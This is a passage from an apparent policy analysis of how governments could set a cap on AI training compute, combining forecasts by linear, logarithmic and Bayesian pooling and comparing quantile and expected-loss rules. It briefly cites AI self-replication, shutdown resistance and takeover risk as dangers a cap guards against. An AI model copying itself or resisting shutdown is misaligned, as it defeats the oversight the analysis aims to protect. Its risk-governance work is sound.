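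Company lists also serve a different purpose from a cap. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Requiring measurability is sensible for a company, which must measure a danger to decide when to add safeguards. A cap doesn't require testing the finished model, so it is more useful for dangers that are hard to measure. OpenAI lists a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown as a research topic because how it would cause harm is not yet well worked out, but a government setting a cap would have good reason to include it.

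The lists also change often. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, to explain how it meets Californian and European legal requirements. The company says its older framework is still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), so it now has two lists. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the older framework was about to change too. An agreement that used a company's list would let that company influence its own cap by revising the list.

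According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers research on their likelihood too immature. For a compute cap, immature research is a reason to widen the probability distribution over how much compute the danger requires. With a median of 10^29 FLOP, doubling the standard deviation from 2 to 4 orders of magnitude raises the probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough from 0.6% to 10.6%, whereas leaving the danger out sets that probability to zero.

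## Combining the estimates into one distribution

A government that wants a single probability for its cap has to combine estimates that differ in method, target and date. The table compares four of them. The last column assumes the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve.

| Estimate | Capability | Algorithms | Median FLOP (80% range) | With the algorithms of December 2026 |
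|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | Transformative AI | 2020 | 10^35 (10^29.4 to no limit) | 10^32.1 (10^26.6 to no limit) |
| Direct Approach (Epoch AI) | Transformative AI | 2023 | 10^32.2 (10^25.8 to 10^38.6) | 10^30.8 (10^24.4 to 10^37.1) |
| Time horizons | Automated coding | 2026 | 10^30.7 (10^28.8 to 10^33.2) | The same |
| Metaculus, eight forecasters | None: largest run before world output grows 30% in a year | Those of an unknown future year | 10^30.7 (10^28.6 to 10^39.0, probability not stated) | Conversion fails |

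Most of these ranges are partly reconstructed. Cotra published medians and weights for her anchors, so the first row assumes that each anchor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 OOM. Its range has no upper end because she reserved 10% of the probability for requirements above all six anchors. The second row is calculated from Epoch AI's inputs and its correction for an upper bound, but leaves out Epoch's update for past runs that did not produce transformative AI. The third row combines the power law between time horizons and compute with a guess that automated coding needs a horizon of about one working year.

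The conversion fails for Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* because nobody knows when that year will come or how good algorithms will be by then. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters expect GWP growth to exceed 25% about five years after general AI arrives. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow by 3.5 OOM in that time, far beyond what general AI required.

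The AI Futures Project has no row because it publishes dates and capability-index scores, not FLOP estimates. Its forecasters increasingly doubt that a single figure for training compute determines capability.

The three comparable medians lie within 1.4 OOM of one another, but the probabilities at low compute differ widely. At MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP, with current algorithms, they are about 3% for the biological anchors, 9% for the Direct Approach and 0.001% for time horizons. The 3% is a little too high, because the assumed bell curves leave out Cotra's cut at low compute.

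### Averaging or multiplying

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If source i has weight wᵢ and gives a probability Fᵢ(x) that the onset is at or below x, the combined probability is

P(onset ≤ x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(x)

Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probability densities instead. It raises each density to the power of its weight and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

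f(x) ∝ f₁(x)^w₁ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ

The weights add up to 1 under both rules. Bayesian combination treats each source as a measurement of the onset with its own error. The analyst starts from a prior distribution and multiplies it by the likelihood of each measurement, which is the probability of getting that result if the onset were x. If the errors are independent, every extra source narrows the resulting distribution.

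Suppose five sources each give a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Four have a median of 10^30 FLOP and the fifth has a median of 10^24.5. The fifth source gives a 69% probability that the onset is at or below 10^25 FLOP, and the other four give practically none. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.2 × 69%, or about 14%. Logarithmic pooling gives a bell curve of the same width centred on the average exponent, 28.9. This puts 10^25 FLOP 3.9 standard deviations below the centre, so the probability is 0.005%.

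| Method | Median onset | 1% quantile | Probability at or below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 10^29.7 FLOP | 10^22.9 FLOP | 14% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 10^28.9 FLOP | 10^26.6 FLOP | 0.005% |
| Bayesian, independent errors and a flat prior | 10^28.9 FLOP | 10^27.9 FLOP | practically zero |

The medians differ by less than one order of magnitude, but a government that accepts a 1% risk could set its cap about 5,000 times as high under logarithmic pooling as under linear pooling.

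The Bayesian answer is the most precise but the least believable. If all five sources had independent errors of the stated size, the chance of their medians disagreeing this much would be less than 1 in 10,000. Before multiplying the distributions, an analyst should conclude that at least one source is wrong or that its range is too narrow.

Linear pooling is the right way to combine rival theories when at most one is true. It also preserves a minority warning. If a source with a fifth of the weight puts the probability of danger at 70%, it adds 14 percentage points to the combined probability, whatever the other estimates are. But this also means one careless source can determine the cap.

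Logarithmic pooling is better for well-calibrated people who have considered the same question and know different things. An analyst can pool first and then update on new evidence, or update first and then pool, and get the same result. But if a single source gives an onset zero probability, the pooled distribution does too. A probability very close to zero can also nearly rule out an onset, because the rule uses the far tails exactly as given. In the example, the four agreeing curves put 10^24.5 FLOP at 5.5 standard deviations below their median, and hardly any forecaster could mean to give it so little probability.

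The tails matter just as much in a common variant that takes the geometric mean of the odds at each compute level. With the five bell curves, this variant gives a probability of 0.0007% at 10^25 FLOP. It would give 1.8% if the sources had used Student's t distributions with three degrees of freedom and the same quartiles. Linear pooling gives 14% in both cases.

The choice of pooling method also matters for the real estimates. With equal weight on the three comparable rows of the first table, the probability at MIRI's cap is 3.8% under linear pooling and about 0.3% under the geometric mean of odds. Linear pooling seems the better choice for a cap because the rows come from rival methods, none of which has a tested lower tail.

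No pooling rule is right if the sources concern different capabilities. If the fifth source is about biological weapons and the other four are about automated research, all five may be correct, and averaging them would hide the point at which the first danger appears.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Sources that share data or assumptions provide less evidence than their number suggests. If n sources have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, they are worth

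n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth 1.7, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

Shared flaws have an even larger effect on the lower tail. Suppose each of the four agreeing sources has a 10% chance of being worthless and the fifth has a 20% chance. A worthless source gives any exponent from 20 to 40 with equal probability, and the analyst's prior for the onset is uniform over the same range. If the sources fail independently, a Bayesian calculation gives about a two-in-a-million chance that the onset is at or below 10^25 FLOP, because all four agreeing sources would have to be worthless and still give nearly the same wrong exponent.

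If the four sources rely on the same data and fail together, the disagreement has three realistic explanations: only the fifth source is worthless (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), only the other four are (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), or all five are (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The probability that the fifth source is right is therefore 0.08 / 0.28, or 29%, and the chance of an onset at or below 10^25 FLOP is about 22%.

Published models share many of their inputs. Most of the recent ones rely on Epoch AI's figures for the compute of past training runs and its growth. GATE and Davidson's takeoff model both take their compute requirement from Cotra, so counting all three as separate sources would triple the weight of her anchors. The conversion to current algorithms adds another shared source of error. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the medians in the table are too high by 3.1 OOM for the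 biological anchors and 1.6 OOM for the Direct Approach.

Kokotajlo was struck that the AI Futures Project's three methods gave nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. But all three methods use the same projections of compute and staff, and the same few people guess the inputs. Kokotajlo lengthened one of his inputs partly out of deference to his colleague Eli Lifland. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they admit they may have favoured their existing views without realising it. Lifland had also seen the output of a simplified version before he set some of his inputs.

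An analyst can reduce double counting by grouping related sources, pooling the estimates within each group, and then weighting the groups equally. In the five-source example, treating the four agreeing sources as one group raises the fifth source's weight from 20% to 50%, and linear pooling then gives 35% instead of 14%. The grouping is a judgement, and it can affect the result as much as the weights do.

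### How Epoch AI chose its weights

In January 2023 Epoch AI reviewed the main forecasts of transformative and general AI. The review combined forecast dates rather than compute requirements, but pooling estimates of the compute at which AI becomes dangerous involves the same choices. Eight staff members rated how likely it was that each of five models had essentially accurate assumptions and methods. Epoch AI scaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, then averaged the ratings for each model.

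| Model | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Probability of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| Rate of major research insights | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Copying a human brain in software | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |

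Epoch AI combined these models using linear pooling, because each model starts from different assumptions. This method multiplies each model's probability by the chance that its assumptions hold, then adds the results. The staff also rated five judgement-based forecasts, this time on whether the forecasters were likely to be well calibrated. Epoch AI combined those forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already weighed many considerations. The median date was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts.

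The five models' combined probability of arrival by 2050 would have been 41% with the weights of the staff member who most favoured the biological anchors, and 16% with the weights of the one who least favoured them. Epoch AI found the combined forecast even more sensitive to the pooling rule than to the weights, because several models put a lot of probability on dates centuries away. The rule matters less near the middle of the distribution, where using the geometric mean of odds would have lowered the models' combined probability for 2050 by only about five percentage points.

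Epoch AI was right to keep the models and the judgements separate. Forecasters often take published models into account, so averaging everything together would have counted the biological anchors twice, once directly and once through the forecasters they had influenced. Some overlap remained, because staff who gave Cotra's model a high weight also tended to weight her personal forecast highly.

### A precedent from climate science

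Climate scientists have had to combine evidence to estimate a similarly important quantity, the warming that would follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gave that range in 2013. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) narrowed the range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* by combining evidence from the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, the warming since industrialisation, and the climates of the distant past.

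"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" first chooses one precise measure of sensitivity, since earlier studies had sometimes appeared to disagree only because they used different definitions. For each of three lines of evidence, it calculates how likely the observations would be at every possible value of sensitivity, allowing for unexpected errors. It then multiplies the three likelihoods and a prior, which gives a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 K and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 K. The paper advises readers to treat the 90% range more cautiously, and a compute cap depends on quantiles even further out.

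Sherwood and colleagues also looked for errors that could affect more than one line of evidence. Some would partly cancel. If scientists have underestimated how strongly airborne particles cool the planet, they will infer too low a sensitivity from modern warming and too high a sensitivity from the dusty ice age. Other errors would add up. Climate models may wrongly predict which parts of the ocean warm most, which would bias the feedback and historical evidence in the same direction. Allowing for that shared error widened the 90% range based on those two lines of evidence from 2.2–6.9 K to 2.1–7.4 K. The effect was small because the shared variance was only a sixth to a third of the variance specific to each line. As a harsher test, the team removed whole lines of evidence. The 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5 K in all their robustness tests.

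An analyst could follow all of these steps for the onset, but shared errors would probably matter more. Suppose two estimates of the onset each have a standard deviation of 2 OOM. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 OOM if their errors are independent, but only to 1.7 OOM if half the variance is shared. The larger standard deviation lowers the 1% quantile by a factor of more than five.

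The climate evidence is also better, because each of the three lines rests on measurements of the real climate, while most estimates of the onset extrapolate to a capability no model has shown. Even so, a critic has since put revised inputs into the same equations and got a 66% range of about 1.8 to 2.7 K, which barely overlaps the original.

### Track records and corrections by judgement

Past accuracy seems a fairer basis for weights than a poll of colleagues. Among the judgement forecasts, Epoch AI's staff gave the highest weight, 0.40, to Samotsvety, a team with excellent results in forecasting contests. But those results mostly show skill at questions that resolve soon, and Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody knew how accurate even a good forecasting site would be about AI in the long term.

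Models have records too. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Davidson, like Cotra, had underestimated the growth of effective compute. Bayesian reasoning can turn such a miss into a weight. Compared with a rival that has the same stated spread σ and was exactly right, a source that missed by d loses weight by a factor of

e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was off by 2.2 orders of magnitude (OOM). Weighting models by that error would give hers 9% of the rival model's weight if the stated spread is 1 OOM, or 55% if it is 2 OOM. But the error doesn't show whether her compute requirement is wrong, so it makes more sense to correct her figure for algorithmic progress than to give less weight to her whole model.

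Track records also go out of date quickly when forecasters keep revising their forecasts. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. A weight based on his older forecast may not suit the new one.

Forecasters do not fully trust their own models either. An earlier AI Futures Project model had a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland moved his personal estimate to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He still moves the current model's dates later, but by less. That model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland's colleague Brendan Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the chances to 60% and 80%.

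Moving forecast dates later makes sense if unforeseen obstacles usually cause delay. The same correction would be risky in a distribution used to set a compute cap, because it would shift probability away from low compute and make the cap look safer. An unknown flaw in the model could also mean that AI becomes dangerous at less compute than the model implies, so the correction should widen the distribution in both directions.

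## How the width of the distribution should shape the cap

Widening a distribution in both directions leaves its median unchanged but lowers a cautious cap. How much the cap falls depends on how a government uses the distribution to set it. The government can choose a probability of danger that it will tolerate, or weigh the benefit of permitting more compute against the harm of permitting too much.

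### Choosing a tolerable probability

Suppose the onset follows a normal distribution in log10 FLOP, with median exponent m and standard deviation σ. A government that tolerates a probability p should set the cap at

log10(cap) = m + z × σ

where z is the standard normal quantile for p. It is −1.64 for 5%, −2.33 for 1% and −3.09 for 0.1%. With a median of 10^29 FLOP and a tolerance of 1%, the cap is about 10^26.7 FLOP if σ is 1 order of magnitude (OOM), 10^24.3 if σ is 2, and 10^19.7 if σ is 4. A cap of 10^26.7 would allow runs about half the size of GPT-6 Astra's. A cap of 10^19.7 would forbid anything more than about three times the size of GPT-1. Yet three analysts who proposed these caps would agree completely about the median.

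At this tolerance, each order of magnitude added to the standard deviation cancels out a 200-fold increase in the median. The Direct Approach and the extrapolation from time horizons have almost the same median with current algorithms. But the 1% quantile for time horizons is 10^27.4 FLOP, while the Direct Approach's is about 10^19.3 if its distribution is roughly a bell curve. Caps set at these two quantiles would differ by a factor of about a hundred million.

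Width matters this much only if the government is cautious. At a tolerance of 40%, the caps for the three standard deviations would be 10^28.7, 10^28.5 and 10^28.0 FLOP. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a similar level of risk. It suggests that regulators might allow each company to incur up to 1% existential risk a month, which in its example would lower the overall risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The AI Futures Project thinks this may be the best the United States could do alone while staying ahead of China. It calls the monthly limit "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

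The aviation standard doesn't transfer directly to a compute cap. With σ at 2, the one-in-a-billion quantile is 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 chip can perform in under two minutes. Nobody has evidence about that part of the curve, so the number comes only from choosing a bell curve.

The quantile rule limits the chance that a permitted run *can* be dangerous, which is higher than the chance of a catastrophe, so a tolerance for catastrophe has to be converted before it is used in the rule. If a government thinks there is a 20% chance that someone would cause a catastrophe if the cap allowed dangerous runs, then accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe means accepting a 5% chance that the onset lies below the cap. With σ at 2, using 5% instead of 1% in the rule raises the cap from 10^24.3 to 10^25.7 FLOP. Setting the cap this way depends on values as much as forecasts, and the experts whom Schuett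 and colleagues surveyed generally agreed that several groups of stakeholders should help set thresholds.

The same calculation can start from a proposed cap and give the probability it implies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four set strict limits on training compute. The four are the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the probability that the onset is at or below each cap if the median is 10^29 FLOP.

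| Proposal | Cap | σ = 1 OOM | σ = 2 OOM | σ = 4 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 0.00003% | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 0.003% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 2.3% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The strictest cap is riskier under the widest distribution than the loosest cap is under the narrowest. Miotti and Aguirre would also require licences from 10^25 FLOP, so they need not consider the probabilities in the last row acceptable. But anyone who calls a cap of 10^27 FLOP cautious has to believe either that the median is well above 10^29 or that the range is quite narrow.

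### Weighing benefits against losses

A fixed tolerance takes no account of what a cap costs. The expected-loss rule does. Let b be the benefit of each additional order of magnitude of permitted compute, and L the loss if the cap turns out to be above the onset. If F(c) is the probability that the onset is at or below 10^c FLOP, the value of a cap at 10^c is

b × c − L × F(c)

Raising the cap slightly is worthwhile as long as the extra benefit exceeds the extra risk. The best cap is therefore the point on the lower side of the curve where the probability density equals b/L. For a normal distribution, that is

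log10(cap) = m − σ × √(2 ln(L / (b × σ × √(2π))))

If L/b is 100, the harm from allowing dangerous AI equals the benefit of permitting a hundred more orders of magnitude of compute. The government should stop raising the cap where the probability density reaches 1% per order of magnitude.

| Rule, with a median of 10^29 FLOP | σ = 1 OOM | σ = 2 OOM | σ = 4 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quantile | 10^26.7 FLOP | 10^24.3 FLOP | 10^19.7 FLOP |
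| Expected loss, L/b = 100 | 10^26.3 FLOP | 10^24.1 FLOP | 10^20.4 FLOP |
| Expected loss, L/b = 10,000 | 10^24.9 FLOP | 10^21.2 FLOP | 10^14.1 FLOP |

With L/b at 100, the two rules give similar caps, but the expected-loss rule allows more risk when the distribution is wide. Under that rule, the probability that the onset lies below the cap is 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.6% for the three distributions, from narrowest to widest. In a wide distribution, each order of magnitude contains little probability, so lowering the cap adds less safety for the same loss of benefit.

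Nobody knows L/b, and people's estimates of it may differ by much more than a factor of 100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs faster economic growth from transformative AI against existential risk, and finds that the results are extremely sensitive to humanity's risk aversion. At a level of aversion it considers realistic, a benevolent planner would avoid the technology in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe, which corresponds to a very high L/b.

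A wider distribution makes this disagreement worse. Raising L/b from 100 to 10,000 lowers the cap by 1.4 orders of magnitude if σ is 1, by 2.9 if σ is 2 and by 6.3 if σ is 4. So negotiators with very different attitudes to risk might compromise fairly easily if the distribution were narrow.

### A cap below models already in use

With σ at 4, both rules forbid training runs that developers completed years ago without any catastrophe. MIRI's proposed cap, though far less extreme, is still below the training compute of some models that anyone can download. Some people accept such strict limits because no one knows where the danger begins. Others say that a cap that would have banned GPT-3 proves that either the rule or the distribution is wrong.

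The critics are partly right about the distribution, because a normal curve with a σ of 4 gives a 31% probability that the onset is at or below 10^27 FLOP without taking account of the runs already done up to that level. If those runs had an 80% chance of revealing the danger, the fact that they were harmless raises the 1% quantile from 10^19.7 to 10^21.9 FLOP. If the chance was 95%, the quantile rises to 10^24.7 FLOP, compared with 10^27.0 for a σ of 2 and the same 95% chance. Width still matters after the update, but a government should not use a very wide curve without updating it on those runs, except for dangers that existing models have already shown.

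Research on tipping points also supports the critics. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models someone who draws on a natural resource that will collapse irreversibly if reserves fall below an unknown level. There is no risk of collapse while reserves stay above their lowest level so far, because the system has already survived that level. By the same reasoning, a training run smaller than a past harmless one should be safe, and a cap well below the frontier gives up useful models without making anyone safer.

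The comparison fails in two ways. The tipping point in the model is fixed, whereas better algorithms lower the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Crossing the tipping point is also immediately obvious in the model, but a dangerous ability can go undiscovered. Décamps and colleagues cite other work that is closer to this case, in which a system passes its tipping point unnoticed and the catastrophe comes later.

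A cap below existing models also gives up less benefit if people can keep using those models. With GPT-6 Astra still available, a new general-purpose model trained with 10^23 or even 10^24 FLOP would be of little use to most people. The benefit b is then small over much of the range below the frontier, which favours a lower cap.

At very low compute, b rises again. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for harmful campaigns using small AI models with the compute needed for ordinary work, including protein structure prediction, object recognition for self-driving cars and spam detection. It finds that existing controls leave enough compute for several kinds of harmful campaign, and that simply tightening them would significantly disrupt legitimate uses. If L/b is 100 above 10^22 FLOP, but each order of magnitude below that is worth ten times as much, the best cap with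 σ at 4 is 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^20.4. Exemptions for particular uses, as in MIRI's draft, would reduce the disruption to legitimate uses but give inspectors more to check.

Enforcement also limits how low a cap can usefully go. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities become hard to find below about 10,000 H100 chips, or 10 megawatts of power. In the study they rely on, software searching satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Deliberate concealment could hide larger facilities too. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, those 100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under four months, whereas reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 10,000 chips. To enforce a cap much below 10^26 FLOP, governments would therefore have to rely more on chip tracking, informants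 and inspections than on satellites.

The risk of secret training weakens the case for a low cap only modestly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will secretly train with 10^25 FLOP whatever the cap is. Lowering the cap below that level prevents harm only in the other half of cases, so L/b is effectively 50 instead of 100. With σ at 2, the best cap rises only from 10^24.1 to 10^24.7 FLOP.

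### What better knowledge is worth

A government that has to set a low cap because it knows so little would gain by learning more, and an invented example shows how much. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at 10^25, 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP of training compute, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Each order of magnitude the cap permits above 10^24 brings 1 unit of benefit, and a cap that allows dangerous training does 50 units of harm.

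Without further evidence, the best cap is just below 10^25 FLOP, which brings 1 unit of benefit and no risk. A cap just below 10^27 would bring 3 units but carry a 10% chance of a loss of 50, for an expected value of −2. A cap just below 10^29 would bring 5 units but carry a 40% chance of the same loss, for an expected value of −15.

If the government knew the onset exactly, it could always set the cap just below that level. The expected value would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.0, so full knowledge is worth 3.0 units. A study that settled only whether the onset is at 10^25 FLOP would allow a cap just below 10^27 in 90% of cases. The expected value would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, so the study is worth 1.8 units.

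| What a study settles | Expected value of the best cap | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| Whether the onset is at 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Whether the onset is at 10^29 FLOP | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Whether 10^27 or 10^29 is right if 10^25 is wrong | 1.0 | 0 |
| The exact onset | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A study that could only distinguish an onset at 10^27 from one at 10^29 would be worth nothing for setting the cap. It could settle an argument between most forecasters, because 90% of the probability lies at those two values, but it would leave the 10% chance of an onset at 10^25 unchanged, and that chance alone is enough to keep the cap where it is. Finding out whether the onset is at 10^29 is worth more than finding out whether it is at 10^25, because a positive answer rules out both lower values, but it is also much harder.

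Real studies would be less conclusive. Suppose that a team looks for the danger at 10^25 FLOP and would find it with probability d if it were there. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the onset is at 10^25 falls from 10% to

0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d)

Raising the cap to just below 10^27 gains 2 units but loses 50 if the team was wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of error is under 4%. That requires d, the study's chance of finding the danger, to be above 62.5%. A study with a 50% chance is worth nothing, because the government would set the same cap whatever the result. At 80% the study is worth 0.84 units, and at 90% it is worth 1.32. One thorough investigation may therefore be worth more than several superficial ones that share blind spots.

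*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a different policy and finds the same benefit from ruling out bad cases. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying AI development by more than a year. The regulator doesn't know how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the promise has to hold for the lowest value the regulator can't rule out. In the main scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services if the promise is kept at the lowest value for which Gan's policy works. They would lose 4.1% if the regulator knew that the scenario's best-fitting value was correct. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so the mechanism is more reliable than the amounts.

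### Why the range may have to become very narrow

Knowing the threshold more precisely might also make countries more willing to cooperate. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought, but lost €15 if the group bought too few. The number needed was 150 on average, but some groups knew only a range.

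When players knew that the threshold was exactly 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding it, and the other six had at least a 30% chance. With a range of 140 to 160, no group had any chance of avoiding it.

The collapse occurs because a wider range makes each chip less valuable to its buyer. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is ten chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish player won't buy it.

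A compute cap creates the same temptation. Suppose a country gets the whole benefit of its own larger training runs but bears only a tenth of the loss if they prove dangerous. If L/b is 100 for the world, it is then 10 for that country. With σ at 1, the country would prefer a cap of 10^27.3 FLOP, while the best cap for the world is 10^26.3. With σ at 2, it would prefer 10^26.6 to the world's 10^24.1. With σ at 4, the density never reaches the country's b/L, so it would prefer no cap. A wider distribution therefore lowers the best cap for the world and gives each country a stronger reason to break it.

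Narrowing the range later may not restore cooperation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played a similar game over ten rounds, knowing at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, which did not help. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132, which increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. Students playing for small sums are weak evidence about governments, which can threaten sanctions and inspect one another. But the experiments give some reason to doubt that a modestly better estimate would modestly improve cooperation.

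### Which studies would help most

Testing small models with the strongest available post-training would probably do the most to settle whether danger begins at low compute. Starting with existing models would be cheapest. Developers have released the parameters of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so several expert teams could apply the newest reinforcement learning, tools and agent software to them and give them plenty of compute for inference. Nobody would have to train a larger model, but the teams would need to secure any dangerous version they produced and the method they used to make it.

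Old models were pre-trained with older data and methods, so failing to make one dangerous does not rule out danger in a new model of the same size. New training runs of 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP with the best current data and methods would test for that danger, and a government could afford dozens of them. These experiments deserve the most funding, provided the teams are skilled enough to have a high chance of finding any danger that exists.

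Repeating the same experiment every year would also show how quickly small runs are improving, which determines how often the cap has to fall. After two years, a threefold and a twentyfold yearly gain differ by 1.6 orders of magnitude, about as much as the cap would fall if σ rose from 2 to 2.7 at a tolerance of 1%.

Disclosure of training compute comes next. It takes almost no effort, but it can only justify lowering the cap, because it provides no evidence that smaller models are safe. Expert elicitation also takes little effort, but the experts' lowest quantiles are hard to check.

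Refining the theoretical methods is probably less valuable than its effect on the estimates implies. If the median stayed the same, measuring how perceptive human judges are would raise the Direct Approach's 1% quantile by about three orders of magnitude. A government should change the cap that much only if it trusts the method, and the measurement would not answer the objection that models can be competent without writing like people.

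### Learning by training larger models

The most direct way to locate the onset is to train larger models and see whether they are dangerous. In the invented example, a run of 10^28 FLOP would show whether the onset is at 10^29, and knowing this is worth 2.4 units. But the run has a 40% chance of being above the onset. If every run above the onset caused the full loss of 50 units, the expected loss would be 20 units. If supervision prevented nine out of ten of these losses, the expected loss would fall to 2 units and the run would be just worthwhile. Whether such a run is worthwhile therefore depends on how safely a laboratory can handle a dangerous model.

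Barnett doubts it could do so safely enough, because nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone. Rival governments would probably demand monitoring of the developer's inference from then on, and even that might come too late if someone had already taken a copy. Barnett also warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

Raising the cap in small steps doesn't necessarily make the experiment safer. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) studies a business that does not know how much a customer will put up with before leaving for good. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is to choose one level of pressure and keep to it, rather than start gently and increase the pressure as the business learns.

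The same reasoning applies to a cap if the only sign of crossing the onset is the disaster itself. With σ at 2 and L/b at 100, the best cap is 10^24.1 FLOP. After a harmless run at that level, the chance that the onset lies within the next order of magnitude is 1.9%, practically the same as before the run. Raising the cap by that order of magnitude would still gain 1 unit, but the expected loss would be 1.9 units.

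Raising the cap in small steps makes more sense if warnings come before harm, or if researchers can learn about the danger while the cap stays fixed. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that people can learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting. When a regulator doesn't know how this learning will go, an adaptive speed limit, which restricts how much the technology can grow in a given time, gives the best worst-case result. It is the only rule with that result that the regulator would never later want to abandon. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related result for a hard limit on total development, which the regulator raises when learning more seems worth the risk and lowers when safety looks worse. Other rules that change over time can do far worse if the learning goes badly.

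Both results favour a cap that governments can revise over a permanent one, but the regulator would still need a distribution to judge how dangerous the next step might be. A limit on how fast AI training compute can grow would also have to count effective compute. If each year governments raised the cap by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) and algorithms became three times as efficient, the effective limit would rise almost tenfold annually.

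## Whether governments could agree on one estimate

To revise a cap, governments need someone to keep the probability distribution it is based on up to date, and rival states must trust whoever does this. As of December 2026, no international body appears to have published an estimate of how much training compute makes AI dangerous. Two scientific panels and a network of government institutes could plausibly attempt one.

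### The bodies that exist

Countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular review of the evidence on AI safety. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but more than 100 independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio controlled the content. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Proposing a compute cap would therefore go beyond the report's present role, but publishing a probability distribution for the dangerous level of compute might not.

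The experts also issue shorter updates because the field moves too fast for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). That update gives three leading developers' recent decisions to apply enhanced safeguards as an example of how companies manage risk.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two members are American and two are Chinese, all serving in a personal capacity.

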